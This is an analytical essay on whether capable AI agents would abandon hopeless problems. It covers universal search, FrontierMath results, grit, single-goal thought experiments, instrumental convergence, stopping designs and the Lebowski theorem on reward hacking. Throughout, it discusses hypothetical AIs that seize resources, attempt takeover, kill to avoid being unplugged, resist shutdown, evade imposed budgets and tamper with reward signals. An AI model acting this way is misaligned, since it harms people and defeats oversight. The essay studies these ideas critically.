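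In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin extended this idea to every possible method. His *universal search* runs all programs side by side and checks the answers they produce. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the running time, so a 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the total. If that program would find the solution in one second on its own, the search finds it in about a million seconds, or 12 days, not counting the time needed to check answers. Nobody needs to know in advance which program works, but there must be a reliable way to check an answer.

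In this form, Levin's search is far too slow to use. Twenty bits is less than three letters of text, and a 100-bit program is delayed by a factor of about 10^30. A practical agent would spend most of its time on the methods that look promising and a little on the rest. The search also has no rule for stopping. If the problem has no solution, the search runs forever, so the agent still has to decide when further searching is not worth the resources.

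Hedging makes an agent's behaviour harder to judge from outside. An agent that divides its time among many methods, because it does not know in advance which will work, will spend most of that time on methods that fail. An observer could wrongly conclude that the agent does not recognise futility.

### When it is better to wait

A task may be out of reach now but easy later, in which case the agent should wait. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when it is better to delay a long calculation until computers are faster. The paper is partly humorous, but its mathematics is sound.

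Suppose that the computing power available for a fixed price doubles every D months, and that a job would take L months on today's machines. Someone who waits s months and then buys a computer will finish after

s + L × 2^(−s/D)

months. Waiting makes the first term larger and the second smaller. At the start, a month's delay makes the eventual computer faster by a fraction of about ln 2/D, so it saves L × ln 2/D months of computing. This is more than the month lost if L is greater than D/ln 2. With a doubling time of 18 months, the threshold is 26 months.

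A longer job should wait until it has shrunk to 26 months. The best waiting time is

s = (D/ln 2) × ln(L / (D/ln 2))

For a job of 60 months, the wait is about 22 months. The computation then takes another 26, so the job ends after 48 months, a year earlier than if it had started at once. For almost two years, an outside observer would see the agent do nothing to get a result it wanted.

The saving depends on whether computers keep improving at the same rate. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same argument about waiting but warns that this regular doubling, known as Moore's law, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If the doubling time were 36 months, the best plan for the 60-month job would save less than three weeks. If progress stopped just after the agent decided to wait, the job would take 82 months, including the wait.

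Chess is a more extreme case. Working through every possible position would take 3 × 10^29 years at today's computing speed. If that speed doubled every 18 months without limit, an agent could wait 145 years and then finish the job in 26 months. By then its computer would have to be about 10^29 times as fast as today's. Nobody has good reason to expect this, so the formula is not much use for problems so far out of reach.

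Gottbrath and colleagues also assume that the agent buys one computer and keeps it. An agent that rented computers could start immediately and move the unfinished job to faster machines as they appeared. It would pay for more months of computing but finish sooner than if it had waited. If an agent cannot rely on others to make the faster machines, it may do best to work on better hardware or methods first, rather than waiting or working on the problem directly.

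### How quickly "cannot solve" can expire

AI systems' abilities have recently improved much faster than computing power did under Moore's law. The research organisation Epoch AI tests these systems with a collection of mathematics problems called FrontierMath. In July 2025 it added 50 especially hard problems, called Tier 4, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best score at the time was about 5%. All the systems together had solved only three problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions that the systems had not properly justified. Epoch AI wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

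Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13% of the problems in one run and 17% in two runs combined, because it solved some different problems each time. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% by March 2026. In September 2026, 14 months after Epoch AI introduced the set, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and solved the only problem that no AI system had solved before.

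These scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch gave systems ten times as much text to think with, because more and more of them were reaching the limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones, which left 43. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible as first written, a perfect system could have scored 62% on the original set, where the best score was 5%.

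OpenAI, which makes the GPT systems, paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, which is a reason to be cautious about the benchmark's results. But GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had not seen and 25% on the others, and one would expect the reverse if access had helped. And Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 90.2% on the corrected set, 量子位 reports.

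The faulty problems also show that an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its grading program had been marking correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong. An agent that trusted the grader would have concluded that it could not solve a problem it had already solved.

In July 2025 an AI system could correctly have concluded that it could not solve most of Tier 4, but the problems did not stay out of reach. Waiting for its successors would probably have achieved more than another year of effort by the same system. The stopping rule in the first example treats the agent's ability as fixed. An agent that expects to improve, or to have a better successor, should record the problems it drops so that it or its successor can return to them later.

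Tier 4 is a favourable case, because the problem writers already knew the answers. Open problems come with no assurance that they can be solved, and Astra resolved only 3% of the Erdős conjectures within the original budget. But judgments about open problems have also gone out of date quickly. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's announcement that an early version of Astra had found solutions to ten open problems for about $2,000 in total. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that it had failed on other major problems and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, but that the company had not spent much on each.

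By October, OpenAI was claiming to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says this took a large swarm of AI agents and, reportedly, millions of dollars of computing. If the claim holds up, the earlier attempts failed mostly because OpenAI had spent too little on them. An agent that followed the stopping rule would also spend far more on a Millennium problem than on an ordinary one, because a solution is worth so much more.

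### The argument from grit

The discussion so far has assumed that each failure lowers the agent's confidence by as much as the evidence warrants. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) argue that an agent with long-term goals may have good reason to resist some of that evidence.

People who face repeated setbacks often quit because they stop believing that more effort will be enough, even though they value the goal as much as before. An example is a doctoral student who gets a poor grade, misses deadlines and waits longer than expected for feedback. Losing that belief can also lead to what philosophers call sour grapes, where someone decides that a goal was never worth having because it now seems out of reach.

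If the student always chose the option with the highest expected utility, she would leave as soon as another career looked slightly better. Morton and Paul think an agent with this habit could rarely finish a difficult project, because most such projects have periods when success looks unlikely. An agent that wants to achieve anything difficult therefore needs commitments that last through those periods.

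Morton and Paul argue that an agent should not simply refuse to reconsider, because quitting is often the right decision, and someone who ignores bad news cannot correct what is going wrong. They also consider a view, taken from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, that someone who has sincerely decided to do something that is up to them should believe they will do it, even if most people in their position fail. But the student doesn't know whether getting a doctorate is up to her. It may take more talent or support than she has, and she can find out only by paying attention to how she is doing.

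Their own proposal is that commitment should raise the amount of evidence the agent requires before it changes its mind. They argue that evidence about a distant goal is often too weak to force a single conclusion, so two rational people can disagree about when to despair. An agent may therefore adopt whichever reasonable standard of evidence best serves its goals, and one that makes it slower to lose confidence will help it finish difficult projects. Persisting when no reasonable standard supports it is delusional.

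The earlier example gives a rough test of the proposal. The agent with a solution worth 100 stopped after 28 units. If it counts each failure for only half as much once it has committed itself, it will stop after about 55 units instead. By its original estimates, the extra effort has a 15% chance of success, which is worth 15, and takes about 25 units on average. Judged from the point where it would have stopped, grit therefore leaves it about 10 worse off on average.

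But an agent that started with q = 0.8 instead of 0.5, and then took full account of every failure, would also stop after about 55 units. If the initial evidence was thin enough to allow either estimate, the longer search was a reasonable choice. The argument from grit therefore works best where the agent has little to base its first estimate on. Even then, grit only delays quitting. An agent 99% sure at the start would stop after about 120 units.

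This does not answer the objection in *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) that Morton and Paul have trouble connecting an agent's reasoning before it commits to its reasoning afterwards. If the agent thought 0.5 was right when it decided to start, it is hard to see why that decision should later entitle it to act as if the figure had been 0.8. If 0.8 was also reasonable, the agent could have used it from the beginning. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) instead explains perseverance through hope, which avoids part of the difficulty because someone can hope for a success they consider unlikely.

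The argument is probably weaker for very capable agents than for people, because Morton and Paul rely partly on human limits. People cannot foresee everything a long project will demand, and they lack the working memory to take account of every new fact. An agent that could plan the whole project would allow for bad periods in advance. Like the archivist, it would continue through many failures because its calculations favoured continuing, and it would not need to resist the evidence. But for an open problem, even a very capable agent may have little evidence about whether a solution exists, so reasonable agents could still disagree.

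People can also instruct a model to persist. In October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, results from an unreleased model. The Indian Express reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, which it described as solutions or significant progress. The commentator thezvi (2026) quotes part of the prompt in *New Math from OpenAI*: "Even if the problem is 'open,' the intention is that you should resolve it". OpenAI was in effect telling the model not to be discouraged because everyone else had failed.

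That was reasonable advice, because human failure is weak evidence about what a new and very different system can do. The results do not show how much the advice helped, since that would require giving a similar model the same problems without it. Following it also took little computing. The average result took about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so OpenAI could let the model fail on most of the problems without losing much. Morton and Paul doubt that people in poverty should be as slow to give up as people who can afford to fail, and the same would apply to an agent with few resources to spare.

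## Goals that keep an agent working on a hopeless problem

An agent with few resources has to give up early on a hopeless problem because it needs them for other things, but one with a single goal has no other use for its resources, however many it has. Three well-known thought experiments describe such agents. In each, a goal that sounds harmless leads the agent to take far more resources than anyone intended.

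### Three agents with one goal each

The Riemann hypothesis is an unproven conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Those points determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove it might use up the Earth to build supercomputers to search for proofs more efficiently. The story is mostly repeated second-hand. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes it from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In a common variant, the AI uses up the whole solar system.

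Suppose the AI looks for a proof by checking candidates in order of length, so that every extra bit doubles the number of candidates. If it started with a one-kilogram computer and turned the Earth's 6 × 10^24 kilograms into more of them, it could search proofs about 82 bits longer in the same time, or roughly ten characters of text. A cleverer search would gain more. An agent that cared about anything else would hardly destroy a planet for ten characters, but an agent that cared only about the proof would do it if the extra characters improved its chances at all and it had no better plan.

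Omohundro opened *The Basic AI Drives* with the question "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" The robot that robs banks to pay for chess tutors also has reason to protect itself. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it gains by killing the roboticist, because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder. Omohundro adds that it would store copies of itself in different places and resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers too, since that would mean less chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to the fact that a robot plays no chess while it is switched off. He writes that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to friends, but that adults at his lectures have stood up red in the face to object.

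The robot can win chess games, but it keeps playing because no number of wins completes its goal. Bostrom's *infrastructure profusion* is stranger, because the agent may already have achieved its goal. *Malignant AI failure mode* defines the term as turning large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, in a way that blocks humanity's long-term potential. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a version of his paperclip-counting agent with a goal of ten. The agent makes the paperclips easily but keeps counting them, because its cameras may be faulty or its memory wrong. More sensors and computers would reduce this doubt but could never remove it completely.

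Bostrom argues that even an agent that cared only about what happened on its home planet could have reasons to expand beyond it. It could use outside resources to compute better plans for the planet and build stronger defences around it. Self-copying probes would make expansion easy, because the agent would only have to build and launch one that worked. But he limits the claim to agents with that sort of technology and no serious rivals. Without an easy way to expand, an agent may find that more resources are not worth acquiring, and one that starts late may find that others have already taken them.

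### Why a single goal takes everything

Suppose an agent has resources R and spends x of them on a problem. Let p(x) be its chance of solving the problem and V the value of a solution. If it values nothing else, its expected utility is

V × p(x)

If more resources always improve the chance of success, even slightly, the best choice is to spend them all (x = R). The size of V doesn't change this, because doubling V doubles the value of every option. Difficulty doesn't change it either, because the same plan is still best if the problem becomes so hard that every plan has a millionth of its former chance.

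The agent gives up nothing else it values by working on the problem, but it still has to choose its methods carefully, because an hour of computing spent on a poor method can't be spent on a good one. It will also reject an attempt to gain resources if the attempt lowers its overall chance of success. Suppose quiet work on its present computers gives it a 2% chance of a proof. An attempt to take over the Earth would succeed one time in ten and then give it a 15% chance, but a failed attempt would get it switched off. The attempt therefore gives it only a 1.5% chance of a proof overall, so it doesn't try. If it became capable enough to succeed one time in five, the overall chance would rise to 3%, and it would attempt the takeover even though its goal hadn't changed.

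A second goal changes the calculation. Let G(R − x) be the value the agent gets by spending the rest of its resources on something else. It now wants the largest total of V × p(x) + G(R − x), and unless one goal should get everything, the best division is where

V × p′(x) = G′(R − x)

The primes mean the gain from one more unit, so this is the resource balance principle in symbols. Suppose the agent has 100 units of computing. Each unit spent on the Riemann hypothesis raises the chance of a proof by one in a million, and a proof is worth a million, so each unit is worth 1. For the other goal, the first unit is worth 20, the second 10, and the yth 20/y. The twentieth unit is worth 1, so the agent gives 20 units to the other goal and 80 to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis were ten times harder, each unit spent on it would be worth 0.1. The hundredth unit spent on the other goal would still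 be worth 0.2, so the agent would spend nothing on the hypothesis. An agent with only the hypothesis to work on would spend all 100 units on it in both cases.

A second goal draws resources away from a hopeless problem only if it can still use them. An agent that wants a cup of tea and a proof will make the tea and then spend everything else on the proof. A goal of not harming people works differently, because it rules out some ways of getting resources no matter how many the agent already has.

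If the agent is certain that the problem has no solution, p(x) is zero for every x. Working on the problem, sitting idle and dismantling the Earth then all have the same expected utility, so the theory gives the agent no reason to continue or to stop. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, an agent can have many equally good strategies, and they do not specify which it takes. In practice, the builders might have programmed the system to halt when its options tie, but that behavior would come from the program, not from the theory.

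A tiny doubt can also break such ties. If the agent thinks there is one chance in 10^40 that the proof of impossibility contains a mistake, looking for the mistake is better than anything else it could do. So a single-goal agent puts all its resources into the task even when it is almost sure it will fail, and only complete certainty leaves it free to do anything else. Knowing that the task is beyond it gives the agent a reason to do something else only if it also wants something else.

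### Tiny chances of enormous value

An agent with other goals can still spend most of its resources on a hopeless problem if a solution is valuable enough. If the chance of success is one in 10^30, the solution would have to be worth more than 10^30 times what the agent could get by using those resources elsewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should pursue such a large gain when the chance of getting it is so small.

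In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the person has only about a 2 in 10^22 chance of getting any of them and will almost certainly die at once.

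Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of judging trades between the size of a prize and the chance of winning it has an unattractive consequence. A reckless theory implies that it is better to give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a big enough one. A timid theory permits refusing a trade that would increase the prize enormously for almost no extra risk. The only way to avoid both is to accept that, in a series of gambles, each can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

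Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless verdict in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. He doesn't find it appealing, but he argues rejecting it is worse. Someone who rejects it must either judge choices with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability matter absurdly much. Their choices may also have to depend on distant events they cannot affect.

The timid view gives some support to the argument that a capable agent would drop hopeless tasks. In the first chess example, a strategy worth a million did not justify the attempt when the chance of success was below 1 in 100,000. If a million is the most that anything can be worth to the agent, no other prize could justify an attempt at those odds either, and the agent doesn't have to know what the prize is. But a ceiling on value gives an agent no reason to stop if it has nothing else to do.

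Another suggestion is to ignore any chance below a cutoff, such as one in a million. The result depends heavily on what the agent counts as one attempt. If the archivist had ten million boxes to search instead of 100, each would have a one in 20 million chance of containing the letter, so she would never open one. If the agent applied the cutoff to whole plans instead, it could still pursue a thousand projects that each have a one in ten million chance of success, because the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in 10,000.

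Beckstead, Thomas and Wilkinson discuss what an agent ought to prefer, which doesn't predict what an AI will do. Someone could build a reckless system or a timid one. But anyone who claims that every rational agent would abandon a nearly hopeless problem, however valuable its solution, is taking the timid side in an unresolved dispute.

### Would an intelligent system find the goal pointless?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less" any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. It is the usual answer to the common intuition that a system clever enough to dismantle the Earth would be clever enough to see that a proof isn't worth it. Bostrom allows that a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, that having goals at all may take some intelligence, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent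 for long. The thesis also covers only which agents are possible, not how likely they are or how easy they are to build. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform that task than something picked at random.

The thesis fits the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, an AI could believe that its goal was pointless but have no desire that would lead it to act on that belief. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them.

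Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?* that the usual case for AI danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and people with general intelligence can think about which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If they are right, a system limited to instrumental intelligence might pursue a pointless goal forever but would not be capable enough to take over, while a generally intelligent one could reconsider the goal.

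A defender of the thesis can answer that an agent may be able to reconsider a goal without having a reason to change it. The Riemann system could write an excellent essay on why a proof isn't worth a planet, if that helped it get the proof. The essay would change what it did only if it also wanted its goals to be worthwhile. If Müller and Cannon insisted that responding to such reasons is part of general intelligence, someone would still have to show that a system good enough at science, planning and persuasion to be dangerous must also respond to them. That seems to be a question about how minds work, which neither side can settle by choosing a definition.

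Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from a premise Bostrom accepts, that nobody can write a complicated goal into a program in full. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with no paper left. The system would have to learn the rest of its goal. But learning requires a standard for getting things right, and if another goal supplied that standard, it would be the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard instead. The system adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together, and treats neither as fixed.

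He thinks ethics can come in at this point. He admits that coherence alone may not be enough, since it seems possible to imagine a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. So he argues that any superintelligence would also have certain beliefs that, together with coherence, would lead it to behave ethically.

Petersen also answers Bostrom's claim that a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could still plan perfectly well. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version, in which a woman called Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know the whole plan. She is planning against herself, so her odd preference seems to make her worse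 at getting what she wants.

This is a good answer about Hortense, but it does not easily extend to the Riemann system, whose goal stays the same from day to day. Petersen's argument about learning also barely applies to that system. The hypothesis can be stated exactly and Lean can check a proposed proof, so few details of the goal are left to fill in. Counting digits of pi is just as precise a goal. His argument is stronger for a goal like curing cancer, where somebody has to decide what counts as an acceptable cure.

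Precise goals that nobody wanted might also arise by accident. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that this is strong evidence about advanced systems, because broader training should leave less room for such mistakes. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

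The refusal is evidence that the model understood what people want from a cure, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with the power to act. *Superintelligence 12* gives the standard reply that a clever AI might know exactly what we meant and still pursue the goal it actually has. Thorstad's best point is that people may not have to reduce what they want to a single crude target when they give an AI its goal, if they can instruct a system that already understands them.

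### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The thought experiments also rely on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He reasons that because these things would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

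Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help with its goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that a separate argument is needed to show an agent would pursue that much. Gallow makes a similar point without appealing to moral values. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

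Thorstad's bank robbery example affects the prediction that real systems will be like the Riemann system, but not the Riemann system itself, which has no scruples in the story. The milk example applies to single-goal agents too, as a comparison with Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model shows. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that the agent doesn't care what happens in one of them, such as the region where people live. A *cheap lunch* is a plan in that region that eventually returns all the resources it uses and produces more, as solar panels return the energy that went into making them. Carrying out a cheap lunch with resources it isn't using elsewhere never makes the agent worse off. But in their model only the final state of the universe has value, so a delay doesn't matter in itself, whereas every minute of delay matters to the person waiting for milk.

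The goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis fits the model better than the milk example does. If the agent doesn't care when it gets the proof, it loses nothing by spending a century building computers, provided that it survives the century. So Gallow's objection is weakest against patient agents working on very hard problems.

Gallow also asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagines choosing them at random from all possible ways of valuing complete outcomes. In any one-off decision, the agent is then as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse, so we have no reason to expect it to prefer taking over the Earth to calculating pi. With three or more options, the odds of choosing each can differ slightly. Under a further assumption about how the desires vary, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one of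 Gallow's illustrations, the probabilities of choosing the three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds that, over a series of decisions, the agent has some bias towards keeping its desires and having more choices later. He concludes that this gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fears.

The result depends on how one picks the desires. Gallow's agents can care about any detail of what happens, including which option they choose, so a wish to avoid taking over the Earth is as likely as a wish to do it. Bostrom's examples are goals about outcomes, such as the number of paperclips in the universe. If training tends to produce goals of that kind, more resources will help more often than Gallow's calculation suggests. When the goal is already known, as with the chess robot or the Riemann system, one can skip the sampling and ask directly which plan gives the most wins or the best chance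 of a proof.

Thorstad raises a related problem for mathematical results about shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain simplified environments, shutting down is rarely the best choice when rewards are shuffled among the possible states. A system that is off stays in one state, while a running system can reach many, so the highest reward is more likely to be in a state that only a running system can reach. Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad considers two conclusions: either this is an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same thing. He leans towards the second,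 in which case counting states is little help in predicting whether an agent would resist shutdown. This doesn't affect Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, which rests on the robot's goal and not on a count of states.

### Designs that would make an agent stop

People who accept the thought experiments can still build an agent that gives up, but several obvious designs work less well than they seem to. One is to give the agent a limited goal. This doesn't help with the Riemann hypothesis, because one proof is already enough to meet the goal, and the agent keeps working because it hasn't found one.

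A limited goal does help with an easy task, like making ten paperclips, if checking uses resources that the agent values for another reason. Suppose having ten paperclips is worth 1, the agent sees a 1% chance that it hasn't made them, and each check halves that chance. The first check is worth 0.005 and the second 0.0025. If each check uses resources that would be worth 0.000001 elsewhere, the agent makes 13 checks and stops.

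A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes telling the system to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argues that a system able to understand "ten paperclips" could understand the rest too. That may be so, but every action disturbs something, so the designer would still have to convey how much disturbance is acceptable.

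An agent that discounts time values later success less than earlier success. If the value of a proof falls by 10% a year, a 10% chance of getting one a century from now is worth less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting one today. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons would make long investments in infrastructure less attractive than working on the problem directly. This would protect the Earth from some slow projects, but the agent would keep working because even a heavily discounted chance of success has some value.

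Bostrom adds that discounting need not stop an agent from expanding either. The agent discounts the resources it would use to launch a probe in 100 million years by nearly the same factor as the resources the probe would bring back, so if the launch is worthwhile then, it is worth planning for now. This holds even though an exponential discount reduces the present value of new resources much faster than the speed of light lets the agent gain them.

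A deadline limits an agent more strictly than a goal of acting "as soon as possible." An agent with the looser goal could spend years checking that the milk it delivered had arrived. If it must deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it does afterward can affect whether it succeeded. It then has no reason to prefer one option over another, so the designer still has to tell it to switch off. Before the deadline, it has as much reason as ever to take any resources that would help.

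Experimenters can also impose a fixed budget from outside, like the $300 limit for each Erdős conjecture. This works as long as the agent can't get round it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warns that an intelligent system would treat a barrier to its goals as one more problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, for example, it might build other agents to do the work. The budget could instead be part of the goal, so that a proof counts only if the agent used less than a set amount of energy to find it. The agent would then gain nothing by exceeding the limit itself. But the designer would have to decide whether to count energy used by the agent's copies or by people it persuaded to help.

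*Satisficing* is Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* argues that people make decisions this way and that any sensibly designed mind would too. Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers Want to Become Maximisers*, illustrates how a satisficer differs from an agent with a limited goal. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and the satisficer is content with an expected utility of 9, it is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, and it doesn't need to count them again.

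Armstrong worries that a satisficer that can rewrite itself could get to 9 by becoming a maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility. A maximiser would normally do at least as well at making paperclips, so the change would meet the satisficer's standard. If making paperclips requires a complicated plan and the satisficer can rewrite itself easily, becoming a maximiser may be its easiest acceptable option. The standard doesn't rule this out, even though the resulting agent will not stop at 9.

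The title of Armstrong's essay slightly overstates its argument. A satisficer doesn't prefer becoming a maximiser to any other option that is good enough, so its choice depends on how it searches. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds and starts with ordinary ones, it may never consider rewriting itself. A designer could also make the agent prefer the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources. But this gives the agent something to maximise, and it would need to count the resources used by any successor.

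A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its standard, but that rule doesn't specify what to do when no plan does. Suppose it requires a 90% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis and its best plan offers one in a billion. It might keep looking for a better plan forever, which is the behaviour the design was supposed to prevent. To stop, it needs either a standard that falls as the search continues or a separate instruction to report failure and quit.

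## Whether a capable system would cheat instead of doing the hard task

An agent that can neither solve a problem nor stop working on it may be able to make the problem look solved. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the task it is meant to measure. In its extreme form, *wireheading*, an agent alters its own reward signal or the sensors that feed into it. If cheating like this is always easier than solving a hard problem, a very capable AI might never work on hard problems, much less spend vast resources on them.

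Joscha Bach's "Lebowski theorem", the best-known version of this idea, is that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* treats his joking tweet as an answer to Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bach's AI would see how long that would take and alter itself to be as unconcerned as the Dude, the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The joke was circulating by April 2018, when Handelman (2018) repeated it on a security blog in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*.

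The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had a similar thought in his 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. A history book in the novel explains that a dim machine does whatever people tell it, while a smart one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it. Lem's machines want to be left in peace, whereas Bach's AI pursues reward and would do the work if that were the easiest way to get it.

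Nobody has proved the Lebowski theorem, but one can turn it into an argument with four premises:

1. The agent's final goal is a high reading on its reward signal.
2. The agent is able to tamper with the signal.
3. Tampering is easier than the task.
4. When two routes lead to the same reward, the agent takes the easier one.

An agent that meets all four conditions will tamper with the signal instead of doing the task, even if the task isn't very hard. For example, it won't add up a column of figures if changing a number in memory takes less effort.

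Whether tampering is possible and easy depends on the system. A chess engine that can only output moves has no way to change the score those moves receive. Designers can keep the reward signal on a separate, well-guarded machine that even a much more intelligent agent might fail to break into. But Bach was replying to stories in which an AI takes over a planet. An AI that could do that could probably bribe or trick someone into changing a number, so in those stories tampering looks like the easier route.

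Ease matters less than the joke suggests. An agent that wants only its reward has no reason to save effort, so it will compare the two routes by the reward it expects from each. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting the full reward by doing the task and a 90% chance by tampering, since an engineer might notice the tampering and reset the system. The agent should do the task, even if that takes a thousand times as much work. Tampering is the better choice only if it is more reliable or brings the reward sooner or in a larger amount, which will often be true when the task is close to hopeless.

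### Agents that would turn the hack down

People use "reward function" for two different things. Towards Data Science's *Refutation of The Lebowski Theorem of Artificial Superintelligence* describes the paperclip maximiser as having a reward function that gives higher rewards for more paperclips in the universe. That function depends on the actual number of paperclips, so false camera images of paperclips don't increase its value. The term is also used for a signal, such as a sensor reading or a number in memory, that normally rises with the number of paperclips, and the agent can fake that signal.

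Omohundro used his chess robot to explain why an agent that values the outcome would leave the signal alone. The robot keeps a count of its wins in memory. It expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps playing, and none if it gives up chess and sets the counter to a billion. It would keep playing because it judges the plan by its current goal, which is to win games. An agent whose goal was a high count would prefer the billion. Omohundro expected the robot to reject the change and work hard to prevent it, because a robot that spent its time raising the counter would stop playing chess.

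Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the same point with a pill that changes what a person wants. Most people would refuse a pill that made them want to commit murder, even if promised that they would find murder satisfying afterwards, because they decide with the values they have now. An AI that wanted to cure cancer would likewise refuse a change that left it with a perfect score and the patients still ill.

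Defenders of the theorem reply that people who worry about AI are being inconsistent. These people often argue that nobody can specify a goal precisely enough to be safe, yet they assume the chess robot understands winning well enough to recognize that no trick with its own counter is a real win. If it understands that much, its designers could simply tell it to win as many games as possible without endangering anyone, and to ask when it isn't sure.

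This is a good objection to anyone who assumes that an agent will value what its designers meant, but Omohundro's argument requires only that the agent value something in the world other than the signal. That could be a badly distorted version of chess, such as a universe full of boards piled high with tiny pieces. A false count would be no use to such an agent, even though its designers had failed to give it the goal they wanted. A precise goal like winning at chess is also much easier to convey than an instruction not to endanger anyone. The objection does show that nobody can rule out an agent that values the signal, since a system might acquire that goal if its designers can't control which one it acquires.

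A modified version of the theorem is meant to cover agents that also value outcomes. It predicts that an AI will take the easiest shortcut that it doesn't recognise as cheating. For example, a paperclip maximiser might conclude that the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many paperclips, and so stop making them. But an agent could hardly choose a plan because it was a hack without noticing that it was one. The paperclip maximiser has either misunderstood its goal or correctly worked out what the goal implies. In both cases it would have stopped even if paperclips were easy to make.

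### Agents that would hack and keep working

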